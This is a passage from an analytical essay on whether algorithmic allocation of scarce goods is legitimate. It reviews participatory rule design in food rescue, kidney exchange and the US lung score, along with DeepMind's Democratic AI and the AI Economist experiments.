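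*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a later reply to Danaher, argues that opacity does not make a government illegitimate in itself, but matters because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the paper doubts that standards for human governments apply to them. This may be right about the software, but the council still owes B an explanation when it uses the software to refuse care.

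Jürgen Habermas asks for more than an explanation. He argues that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it through a properly organised debate. Such agreement is unlikely in a town with real disagreements. Defenders of this approach reply that people could agree on which reasons count and still disagree about their weight. A and B might both accept that severe need and large benefits matter, but that would not settle how to divide ten hours.

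### Preferences that form through politics

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that people form their political preferences in groups, over years of working with allies and bargaining with rivals. It disputes the assumption, made in the case for handing allocation to a machine, that people already have preferences and a system only has to collect them.

One of its examples is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, 46 Muslim centres and community organisations, 500 childcare centres and a rural organising project. In 2022, when its members were starting a campaign for a package of social legislation, the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion. The coalition's progressive Christians were furious, but its Muslim members, members from its black barbershops and part of its rural base supported the ruling. The groups' leaders, who had been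 meeting regularly for years, talked it through, restated their shared goals and stayed together. The legislation passed in 2023, when the majority in the state Senate was a single vote. A system that perfectly aggregated the members' views on the day of the ruling would have shown a split and could not have shown support for the compromise, because the members had not yet worked one out.

When politics continues beyond a single decision, the losers also have a reason to cooperate, because they may gain from a later one. Olken describes a village head who persuaded one hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to lobby later for a road for the first hamlet.

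A short encounter seems to do much less. In an experiment by Fulay and colleagues, people who listened for an average of six minutes to recordings of others' experiences said they had learned about the issues, but their support for the policies hardly changed.

Groups can form bad preferences too. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise, and that ISAIAH is not typical of political groups today. ISAIAH's organisers meet for four hours every other Monday, which would be impossible for many people who need home care. AI might help such groups find common ground, but their members would still have to negotiate.

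### Does a voice make people accept a decision?

Some of the best evidence that taking part has value apart from its effect on the allocation comes from Olken's study of villages. Direct voting raised the share of people satisfied with the programme by 13 percentage points, and the share who said the project matched their wishes by 21 points. Where people voted, 84 per cent planned to contribute labour, compared with 70 per cent where meetings decided. Voting did not change the types of project that whole villages chose, and satisfaction rose even after Olken allowed for how well the project matched each person's preferences. But people could say they planned to contribute labour without having to do it, and voting was compared only with meetings that few villagers attended.

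Fulay and colleagues asked 181 Americans to vote on three workplace policies, then told all of them that the decisions had gone against their votes. Some participants had only done the AI interview first, some only saw a display of other people's predicted views with recordings of their experiences, and the rest did both or neither.

The interview raised people's sense of being heard by 0.51 standard deviations but did not significantly raise their trust in the decision. The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not done the interview, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview may have made people feel more invested, so they reacted worse to losing. The display's effect on willingness to comply was smaller, at 0.34, and less certain.

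These results also show why acceptance is a poor test of legitimacy. The researchers had selected the profiles so that a majority seemed to oppose each participant. The display therefore increased participants' trust in results that the researchers had fixed in advance.

People care a great deal about whether they get what they want. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people who got their preferred decision found the decision much more acceptable than people who did not. Swedish experiments that compared referendums, elected representatives and expert officials found that the outcome affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did, and that the outcome also affected how fair the procedure seemed. One participant whom Fulay and colleagues interviewed said, "When it went my way... they must have listened."

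People also react to whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 people in the UK read about tax, welfare and bail decisions made either by officials or with the help of AI. When the text described only the benefits of AI, trust in government was 0.36 standard deviations higher than with officials, but the feeling of losing control was also 0.25 higher. Other versions added a paragraph about one of three risks, which were that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it worked. Each of these raised the feeling of lost control by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations and lowered trust below its level with officials. About two-thirds of these readers wanted the state to use less AI. No version described the failings of human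 officials, so the experiment may exaggerate how much people prefer officials to AI.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich. People consistently regarded decisions by AI alone as illegitimate but were more willing to accept AI that supported human decision-makers.

### What input and oversight leave out

Suppose the council offers residents everything except a part in design, so only the council can choose the rule. An AI interviewer talks to each resident every month. The council publishes the rule and its reasons, and a panel of residents can correct mistakes and stop the software.

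| Argument for participation | What residents would have | What they would lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | A way to tell the council most of what they know | The power to add a new kind of claim to the rule |
| Protection | A remedy for errors and abuse | A remedy for neglect that the rule itself causes |
| Equality | The same rule for everyone | An equal say over the objective |
| Justification | Reasons that they can check | A debate about those reasons before the rule binds them |
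| Preference formation | Separate conversations with an interviewer | A lasting group with something to negotiate about |

Good input would satisfy most of the argument from knowledge, as long as the council acted on it. The experiments on acceptance do not show that people need to help design the system either. The villagers in Indonesia and the Americans who lost their votes all took part under rules that somebody else had chosen, so any gains in trust came from better input or from seeing other people's views.

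Oversight would give people only part of the protection they need. If the software wrongly records that B lives with a full-time carer, the panel can correct it. But if B gets no hours in any week because the council has chosen the greatest-total rule, the panel will find no mistake. The panel could help B only if it could also reject the rule, and it would then be taking part in design.

The arguments from equality and preference formation do require design participation. Residents can't have equal standing if only some people choose the objective, and they have little reason to negotiate with each other about a rule that none of them can change. Habermas's version of the argument from justification also requires it, because he thinks the people whom the rule will bind must debate it. Residents could vote on the objective and on a minimum amount of care for everyone, and let the software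 work out the rest, without each having to adjust weights.

The assembly could also look at the council's test and adopt the software's rules itself, while keeping the power to replace them. The fifty people would then get their care, and nobody would lose their say. The choice is much harder if the assembly sees the figures and still refuses. Danaher believes that legitimacy depends on both the procedure and its results, which allows a trade-off between them, but he does not say how many people could justifiably go without care for the sake of a fair procedure.

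## Have people ever designed such rules themselves?

People outside the design team have helped write rules for sharing out donated food, kidneys and lungs. They mostly answered simple questions about who or what should come first, and software or a committee turned their answers into weights. Only the lung rule seems to have gone into regular use. In 2026, the network that runs it changed the weights before asking the public for comments.

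The food project is the fullest example of a method that Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, calls virtual democracy. Software first uses each person's answers about sample cases to model how that person makes decisions. The models then vote on every real case, so people can influence thousands of decisions without attending a meeting for each one.

### Building a model of each person

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations that need it, and volunteers deliver it. When Lee and colleagues began working with the charity, a few dispatchers made every match by hand, and each might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20 per cent of the organisations got 70 per cent of the donations.

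The researchers spent a year designing a new matching rule with 23 participants, using a framework they had developed called WeBuildAI. Three participants were staff, eight came from recipient organisations, six were volunteers and six were donors. The rule could use eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area, the number of people an organisation served and how long ago it had last received food. The researchers chose factors that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. They left out each organisation's type and address, in case participants used them to guess the race, age or sex of its clients.

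Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients. One might serve 50 people in a very poor area half an hour away, for example, and the other 400 people in a richer area nearby. The software assumed that each person gives every recipient a score,

score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + … + β₈ × donation type

and usually picks the higher one, with some random error. It looked for the β values that best explained that person's choices.

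In a second session, participants wrote a rule by hand, giving points to each factor. In a third, they saw how this rule and the model learned by the software had handled 50 new pairs, and chose between the two without knowing which was which. Ten of the 15 people who got this far chose the learned model, and five chose their own rule. One man who worked at a food pantry preferred his own rule even though it matched only 76 per cent of his answers, compared with 90 per cent for the learned model. He thought that a policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his case-by-case answers.

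How the researchers asked the question seems to have affected what people wanted. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of options, she thought about the daily work and favoured short drives. She kept the model that favoured short drives because she decided it was more practical, though someone else might reasonably have kept the other one.

### Letting the models vote

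For each donation, every participant's model ranks all eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings using the Borda count. All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Since only three staff took part, each of their models had about 15 votes out of 100, while each recipient organisation's model had three.

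These shares can change who gets the food. Suppose the charity from the first section used them for its van-load of potatoes, and that all the models in each group gave the same weight to need:

| Group | Weight on need | Ranking of the pantries | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 0.3 | Hillside, St Anne's, Mill Street | 46 |
| Recipient organisations | 0.7 | Mill Street, Hillside, St Anne's | 24 |
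| Volunteers | 0.9 | Mill Street, St Anne's, Hillside | 19 |
| Donors | 0.7 | Mill Street, Hillside, St Anne's | 11 |

Each vote gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. If each group had one vote, Mill Street would win with 6 points to Hillside's 4. With the real vote shares, Hillside wins by 127 points to 108, although three of the four groups put Mill Street first.

The participants helped choose the vote shares, which counts as taking part in the design. They had less influence over the Borda count. The researchers picked it, explained it to five participants at a workshop and asked the others about it later. People liked it, but three had trouble thinking of any alternative.

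### What changed at the charity

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on 1,760 donations that the charity had received over five months in 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | New rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, from 0 for equal to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
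| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These are good results, but they are weak evidence that participation made the rule better. Picking recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so almost any software that did not reproduce the dispatchers' habits would have spread the food more evenly than they did. The rule also sent more food to poor areas without longer drives, which is more impressive, but a rule written by the researchers alone might have done that too, and they did not test one. The test also could not show whether recipients would have accepted the food or whether volunteers would have signed up to deliver it.

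The effects on the people involved are more convincing. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied a lot, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. The staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations. All the participants said including several groups made the rule seem fairer, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty. The researchers who built the system also conducted the interviews, and one donor said he thought the algorithm was fair partly because he had come to know and trust them.

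Lee and colleagues always intended a dispatcher, not the models, to choose the recipient. The dispatcher would see the 12 highest-scoring recipients, with an explanation of how each group had ranked them. The next step was to try this in daily work, but that does not seem to have happened. In his spring 2026 lecture, Procaccia, who worked on the project, still presented results from the test on old data. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* page, researchers there are looking for ways to use the method more widely with an international food rescue organisation.

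Food Drop, the Indiana programme that redirects rejected truckloads, had much the same problem. One employee made the matches, and a few food banks got most of the food. Mertzanidis and colleagues instead chose a rule through proofs and simulations, and they describe no vote on it by drivers or food banks. Food Drop has used its software since April 2024. In their simulation of Indiana, food per person soon became almost equal across food banks, and drivers went only 12 per cent further on average than their shortest route.

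This comparison shows that a charity can get a more equal allocation without asking anyone to help design the rule. It doesn't show that participation stops software from being useful, because Food Drop handles fewer donations and its rule is much easier to run than 23 models. Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can reasonably design a rule by itself when everyone already agrees on what to measure, but the staff at 412 Food Rescue did not know how to balance need against distance. Food Drop's designers settled that question themselves, so a food bank that thinks the poorest counties should get extra food per person cannot add that to the rule.

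### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets these pairs swap donors. If Ann's donor suits Bob and Bob's donor suits Ann, both patients can have a transplant. Software searches for the set of swaps that helps the most patients, but more than one set may help the same number. If Ann could swap with either Bob or Carl, one of the men would have to keep waiting, and standard software might choose between them arbitrarily.

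Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgements to break these ties. They first asked 100 online workers to name four facts about patients that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The most popular were age, health problems linked to behaviour, and other health problems. The researchers gave each of these two possible values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This produced eight patient profiles, which form 28 possible pairs. Another 289 workers chose which patient should get the kidney in every pair.

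The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which sports statisticians also use to rate players. If two profiles have scores *p* and *q*, the model predicts that a randomly chosen person will pick the first with probability

*p* / (*p* + *q*)

The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no cancer got a score of 1. An otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission got 0.236, so the model predicts that people would choose the first patient about 81 per cent of the time. The 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer got 0.003. The scores describe how often people prefer one patient to another. Freedman and colleagues point out that they do not mean saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

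The software first finds the largest number of transplants it can arrange. If several sets of swaps reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because they had not asked anyone whether one high-scoring patient should come before two low-scoring ones.

They then simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The software matched about 62 per cent of pairs with or without the new scores, but the scores greatly changed which pairs were matched. With the scores, patients with the most popular profile were nearly twice as likely to get a match as patients with the least popular one. Almost all the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Although the scores only break ties, they could greatly reduce the chance of a transplant for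 a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood.

The exact scores made very little difference. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the software matched almost the same proportion of each profile. This is reassuring for anyone worried about statistical details, but it also means that the strength of public opinion hardly matters. A preference held by 51 per cent of people could affect the result almost as much as one held by 95 per cent.

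Freedman and colleagues say that nobody should use their weights for real patients. They would want doctors, patients and donors to take part, with expert advice on questions such as how long someone with skin cancer in remission is likely to live. In most real exchanges, a committee sets the weights, which is not neutral either, and outsiders often find its method hard to follow.

### The lung score

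The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. In 2023, it began to rank lung patients by a single weighted score. Under the old rules, a lung could go to a less urgent patient inside a distance boundary instead of a more urgent patient just outside it. The score still includes distance, but only as a small factor.

While designing the score, the network invited patients, clinicians and members of the public to compare the importance of the score's goals, two at a time. The network's lung committee considered their answers as advice, along with computer simulations and medical evidence, before proposing the weights. The network's board made the final decision.

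HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the weights that applied until 2026. HRSA is the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* explains that the new version raises the weight on placement efficiency, which favours patients near the donor, from 10 to 15 per cent and cuts everything else in proportion. This gives approximately the following weights:

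| Part of the score | Before, % | Since May 2026, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, immune sensitivity and height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18, or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

Small changes like these can reverse a decision. Suppose Dora is very ill and lives far from the donor. She earns 60 of the 90 points for everything except placement, and 3 of the 10 for placement. Evan is less ill but lives nearby, and he earns 54 and 8. Under the old weights, Dora gets the lungs by 63 points to 62. If they earn the same share of each part under the new weights, Dora's total falls to about 61.2 and Evan's rises to 63, so he gets them instead. (The real change also replaced the scales that turn distance into points, which this example leaves out.)

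HRSA had a serious reason to act. Hospitals and the organisations that recover organs sometimes offer an organ to someone further down the list, and HRSA reported in October 2025 that this had become more common for lungs since the score took effect. A fair score doesn't help the patient at the top of the list if the lungs go to someone else. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, the agency told the network to pause its work on related policies while it dealt with the problem. HRSA expected shorter journeys to make lungs easier to place and to help people follow the list.

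The board approved the change in November 2025, although its own lung committee had unanimously opposed it. In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, wrote to HRSA and the network to complain that there had been no patient engagement or clear public communication. The foundation also argued that the problem of lungs going out of sequence had largely resolved itself, and cited modelling that predicted more deaths on the waiting list, especially among patients who are hard to match. A separate study from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, described in RT Magazine, found that policies favouring nearby patients push hard-to-match patients, such as those with blood type O, further down the list.

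Some evidence also suggested that the original score was working. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list after the score was introduced. These findings make an emergency change harder to justify without more data, though they do not show that every weight was right.

The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026. HRSA (2026) then invited comments on them until 3 July. The Lung Transplant Foundation has joined an international society of heart and lung specialists to campaign against the policy. No decision based on the comments seems to have appeared. The public had some input into the original weights, but could comment on the new ones only after they were already being used to allocate lungs.

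### Do the answers represent people's views?

All three projects assume that people's answers to short questions are a good guide to what they think is fair. This assumption is doubtful even for a single person. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) examined how people answered the same kidney comparisons in different sessions, and found their answers unstable enough to warn that software built on them might not match people's values.

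Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, tried to use this instability. Their participants had made about 60 kidney choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with six pairs that came up repeatedly. The researchers gave their software data on how consistent each person had been, to help predict their choices. Accuracy rose in four of six tests and fell in the other two, always by less than one percentage point. It was already around 90 per cent, so software can predict most of a person's choices even if some of them change from day to day.

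Occasional mistakes may not matter much when many models vote. Procaccia describes a theorem about the Borda count. Roughly, errors in predicting people's rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true scores are far apart. Such errors could still decide close cases, and the theorem does not help if many people change their minds in the same direction.

That can happen because answering the questions makes people think. One volunteer at 412 Food Rescue sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. A researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed had seen people care first about their own access to a resource and later about poverty, and compared modelling their values to "trying to hit a moving target". In these cases the later answers are probably better, and a model trained on the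 first day would not reflect them. WeBuildAI let participants retrain their models, and 13 did. But a model in regular use could keep voting for years after its owner had changed their mind, so any charity that adopted the method would need to invite people back to update their models.

The designers also influence the result through the questions they ask and the answers they keep. In the kidney survey, 18 of the 100 workers said that having dependants should count, and five said it should not. The researchers kept only the three most popular categories, so having small children did not affect a patient's score. They had also mentioned age as an example in the question, and they admit that this probably made more people suggest it. Because every patient was 30 or 70, nobody could say, for instance, that age should matter only after 60.

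The people who answered were not typical of the people the rules would affect. The kidney researchers recruited online workers and paid them a dollar or less for each survey. At 412 Food Rescue, people volunteered in response to an email, and all the participants were white except one, who was Asian. Lee and colleagues left out the families who ate the food because the charity had no contact details for them and most of them did not know how the food reached their pantry. The researchers relied on pantry staff to speak for the families, whom they planned to include later. This was practical for a first study, but the families had the most to lose from a bad rule, and pantry staff may care about things the families do not, such as how easy a delivery is to unload.

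### Is participation just for show?

These projects gave people more influence than most projects do. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers whose authors said they used participatory methods to design AI.

| What the people taking part could do | Projects out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
| Shape the user interface, such as how the software explains itself | 80 |
| Shape the purpose and scope of the system | 8 |
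| Influence the model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Decide not to use AI at all | 0 |

Project leaders chose who took part in 74 of the projects. Most of the projects asked people about their preferences or values, and most of those did so only once. Delgado and colleagues conclude that participatory AI is largely consultation. The review covers academic papers from before 2024, so it may miss community projects that were not written up for computing conferences. Ordinary commercial software is unlikely to do better.

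Critics think weak participation can do harm. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) warn in *Power to the People?* of "participation-washing", in which organisations describe a project as participatory when the participation is badly done or when they have already decided what they want. Their most striking example comes from the 1920s, when British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs. This made it look as though Africans were taking part in government, while the chiefs enforced colonial orders. A modern charity or hospital is very different from a colonial government, but a company could use a survey in a similar way, by telling people who object to its software that their community helped to design it.

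Some of the researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed replied that a little participation is better than none. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, and that getting 80 per cent closer to a goal was still a win. Others described managers who judged them by fixed targets, or funding that could run out before they had built a relationship with a community. Most people also have more important things to do than attend design meetings every week. These constraints are real, and virtual democracy is a sensible response to the limits on people's time, since no volunteer could vote on 100 food deliveries a day.

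Delgado and colleagues answer that participation is worse than none if it takes people's time without giving them anything or gets in the way of a more serious process. They want researchers to say in advance which decisions people can make. Birhane and colleagues also want more participation, as long as organisations are clear about who benefits and don't treat it as a substitute for democratic government and regulation.

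By this standard, two hours can be enough for a small decision. A charity can ask its volunteers how far they are willing to drive and use the answer without misleading anyone, as long as it does not then claim that the volunteers designed the software.

One can check whether participation is only for show by rerunning the software with different answers from participants and comparing who would get what. Freedman and colleagues did something similar when they compared matches with and without the public's scores, and found a large effect on hard-to-match patients. 412 Food Rescue could do the same by changing the vote shares or removing one group's models. This would take few resources, and participants could see the results before agreeing to the rule. The test would mean little, though, unless the charity put the rule into use.

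## Can AI invent the rules and people vote on them?

At 412 Food Rescue, people supplied judgements and software turned them into a rule. Researchers have also tried the reverse, in which software invents a rule and people vote on it. This takes less of people's time, because they only have to try a rule and say whether they prefer it to another. This work began with Democratic AI, a project at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to divide money among the players of an online game in whatever way would win the most votes, then held elections with real players.

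### Four players and a common fund

In each round of the game, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule divided it among the players. The researchers began with three rules of their own. Suppose Gus receives 10 coins and the others receive 4 each:

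| Player | Coins put in | Payout: equal shares | Payout: by contribution | Payout: by fraction given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gus | 5 of 10 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Hana | 4 of 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Ivo | 2 of 4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Lena | 0 of 4 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under equal shares, Lena gives nothing and finishes the round with 8.4 coins, while Hana gives everything and finishes with 4.4. In the real games, contributions under this rule fell over time. Paying by contribution gives everyone a reason to put coins in, but Gus stays far ahead with 13. The third rule, which Koster and colleagues call liberal egalitarian, pays people according to the fraction of their coins they gave. Gus finishes with 9.4 coins, less than the 10 he could have kept by giving nothing. When 756 people tried these rules, the poorer players soon learned to give more under the third one, but the richest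 player in each group did not.

### Training on imitation voters

The network needed about 10 million practice games, far too many to play with real people. So Koster and colleagues recorded how roughly 4,000 people played pilot games and trained other networks to imitate them by predicting how many coins a person would give next.

The researchers also gave the imitation players a voting formula based on the pilots, in which the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each rule had paid them relative to the coins they received each round. If one rule paid 10 coins more than another over a whole game, an imitation player who received 10 coins a round would vote for it about 80 per cent of the time. A player who received 2 coins a round would be just as likely to vote for a rule that paid 2 coins more.

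The network that made the rule took as input what each player had received and given in the current round, and output a split of the fund. Imitation players voted between its splits and those of the liberal egalitarian rule, and training gradually adjusted the network so that it won more votes. The researchers then tested the network with real people, added the new records to their data and trained it again.

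### The elections

New players then spent ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, before voting on which to use in the final rounds. A lottery weighted by the votes decided the result, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. A rule chosen by three of the four players, for example, had a 75 per cent chance of being used.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
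| --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Payment by contribution | 60.8% |
| Payment by fraction given | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on rational players | 57.2% |
| Human rule-makers | 62.4% |

The AI's rule competed for votes with a rule that paid players according to the fraction of their coins they gave. Its lead depended on how unequal the players' starting coins were. It won 64.5 per cent of the votes when everyone received 10 coins, but 47.4 per cent under the greatest inequality, where neither rule had a reliable lead.

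The AI's rule is like this close rival, but it returns almost nothing to players who give less than about half of their coins. Gus and Ivo would be near that cutoff.

To test whether the human data mattered, Koster and colleagues trained a second network on simulated players who acted only to increase their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this network produced a rule that paid out mostly to the three poorer ones. Real people in the richest player's position soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poorer players. The two networks did about equally well when everyone started with the same amount.

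For the last contest, 61 former players practised for about an hour and then divided the fund, earning £2 for every vote they won. They were gentler than the AI on rich players who gave little, and they rewarded poorer players too little for giving generously. This is good evidence that the AI was better at the task, but the human rule-makers had no chance to discuss a rule with the people who would live under it. The voters also did not know which rule came from a machine, and Koster and colleagues accept that some might have preferred the human's rule simply because a human made it, had they known.

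### A pool that can run dry

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave an AI a harder problem. A pool starts with 200 flowers, which stand for money. In each round, a rule sets how many flowers each of four players is offered, and the players decide how many to return. The number of returned flowers grows by 40 per cent, but the pool can never hold more than 200, and the game ends if the pool runs out. If everyone keeps 29 per cent of what they receive, the pool can last indefinitely. Out of 100 flowers, for example, they return 71, which grow back to about 100.

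This time the researchers set the network to maximise players' total earnings rather than votes, over 40 rounds, and compared it with three simpler rules in 160 groups. One rule offered every player the same amount, so players could keep more than their share without losing future offers, and only 5 per cent of games still had all four players at the end. Another rule made offers in proportion to what each player had last returned. With this rule, 60 per cent of games reached the end, but none with all four players, because anyone who once returned nothing received nothing from then on.

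With the AI in charge, 65 per cent of games reached the end, and more than half of those still had all four players. Players earned about 150 per cent more in total than under proportional offers, and their earnings were more equal. When players returned nothing, the AI typically cut them off for between one and five rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back. It shared more evenly when the pool was fuller.

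The researchers studied this behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that imitated it. If the pool holds *R* flowers, the rule divides a fraction *w* of them equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, with

*w* = (*R*/200)^22

The large exponent makes the rule strict until the pool is almost full:

| Flowers in the pool | Fraction divided equally | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
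| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | less than 0.1 |

With new players, this rule produced about as much in total as the AI and divided it more equally. A retrained AI later produced a higher total, but again divided it less equally. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand than the retrained AI, and were more eager to play with it again.

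These ratings need some caution because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked, but told people playing under the AI's rule only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Each group also rated only the rule it had played under, so nobody chose between the two.

The players in the pool game could not talk to each other or make agreements. Koster and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which being able to do so increased cooperation, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom had studied how communities organise themselves to manage shared resources. The game is therefore evidence about what a good rule can do for people who have no way to organise, but we can't tell from it whether the AI would do better than a rule the players had agreed on themselves.

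### Taxes for a goal the researchers chose

An earlier project, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), came closer to national policy but gave players even less influence. In a simulation built at the software company Salesforce, artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. A planner network sets income tax rates and shares the revenue equally. The workers and the planner learn at the same time, each adjusting to the other.

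One of the goals the researchers gave the planner was to maximize equality multiplied by productivity. An economy that produces 100 units with an equality score of 0.5 would score 50. If higher taxes cut production to 80 but raise equality to 0.7, the score rises to 56, so the planner would choose the higher taxes. If its only goal were production, it would choose the lower taxes.

In a 2021 paper with the same title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues found that, in a world with four workers, the planner scored 12 per cent higher on this goal than a standard economic formula for setting taxes. They also tried a second goal, average well-being with extra weight on people with low incomes. With ten workers, the two goals led to different tax schedules.

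For the 2020 version, online workers in the United States played a simplified game without trading, under four tax systems in random order, and earned bonuses that depended on their results. The AI's taxes did about as well as the formula on equality times productivity, and better on a measure that favoured the poorest players. This was encouraging because real people behaved quite differently from the artificial workers, and some trapped other players in corners or blocked their way to resources. But the participants had no say in the goal, and a tax schedule could score well on it even if they did not want to live under it.

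### What did the players decide?

| Decision | Democratic AI | Common pool | AI Economist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | Researchers chose votes | Researchers chose total earnings | Researchers chose measures of welfare |
| The rules to compare | Researchers, with the AI's rule added | Researchers, with the AI's rule added | Researchers, with the AI's taxes added |
| The players' part | Voted between two finished rules | Rated the rule they had played under | Worked under each tax system |

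Only the players in Democratic AI took part in design, and their role was small. Their votes affected which rule applied in the last few rounds, and votes from the pilot studies influenced how the network was trained. The players voted after playing under both rules, so they knew the alternative, unlike the mothers in Arnstein's playground surveys.

But the players could not change how many coins each person received. A player who gets 2 coins while another gets 10 might reasonably see that as the main injustice, and no rule on the ballot directly addressed it. They also could not suggest their own rules, such as guaranteeing everyone 3 coins before dividing the rest.

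Koster and colleagues argue that their method spares researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from having to choose an objective for each problem. This is partly right, since nobody at DeepMind had to decide how much weight to give equality, but the researchers did decide to count every vote equally and maximise the sum. They also had people vote on only two rules at a time, which avoids the cycles behind Arrow's theorem, but these can arise when people choose among three or more rules.

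### Majorities and people with little to give

Majority voting is a risky way to divide money. If three people share 12 coins equally, two of them can vote to take 6 each and leave the third with nothing. In the investment game, the three poorer players could always outvote the rich one, and the network trained on rational players produced a rule that served only the poorer players. That rule failed because the rich player could stop contributing. Many minorities lack this protection because they have nothing to withhold.

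Suppose Lena is ill and needs 3 of her 4 coins for medicine. She can put only 1 coin into the fund, so the AI's rule returns almost nothing to her. Equal shares would help her much more, but the other three players might outvote her. The experiment could not detect this problem, because no player needed anything and keeping coins was always a free choice.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious in their game because disadvantaged players usually outnumber the rich one. They suggest changing the network's training goal to protect minorities, much as laws do. That could work, but somebody would have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, and it would be odd to leave that decision to the same majority vote.

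### Rules that are hard to explain

People can try a rule and vote for it without understanding it, but they will then find it hard to predict what it will do in a new situation or to challenge its results. Democratic AI limited this problem by giving the network no memory of earlier rounds, so a chart can show how it splits the fund for any combination of contributions. Players rated the network's rule as more transparent and predictable than equal shares, although equal shares is a simpler rule. These ratings may partly reflect how much they liked each rule.

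The pool network had a memory, and its designers found its behaviour hard to explain. Zheng and colleagues write that nobody can explain their tax schedules intuitively. They also warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and use the AI's results to hide this. They call for inspectable code and full transparency.

The simple pool rule suggests that researchers would do better to use a complicated AI to find out what works and then write a rule that people can read. Total earnings may be somewhat lower, as they were in the contest with the retrained AI. Lower earnings seem acceptable for rules that govern people's income or care, because a voter who understands a rule can also propose a change to it.

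### From a game to an economy

The review *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) covers this line of research. All nine of its authors had worked on at least one of the three projects. They describe the field as largely at a "proof-of-concept stage" and say that the rules it has produced are not ready for real-world use, especially on subjects such as redistribution or public health.

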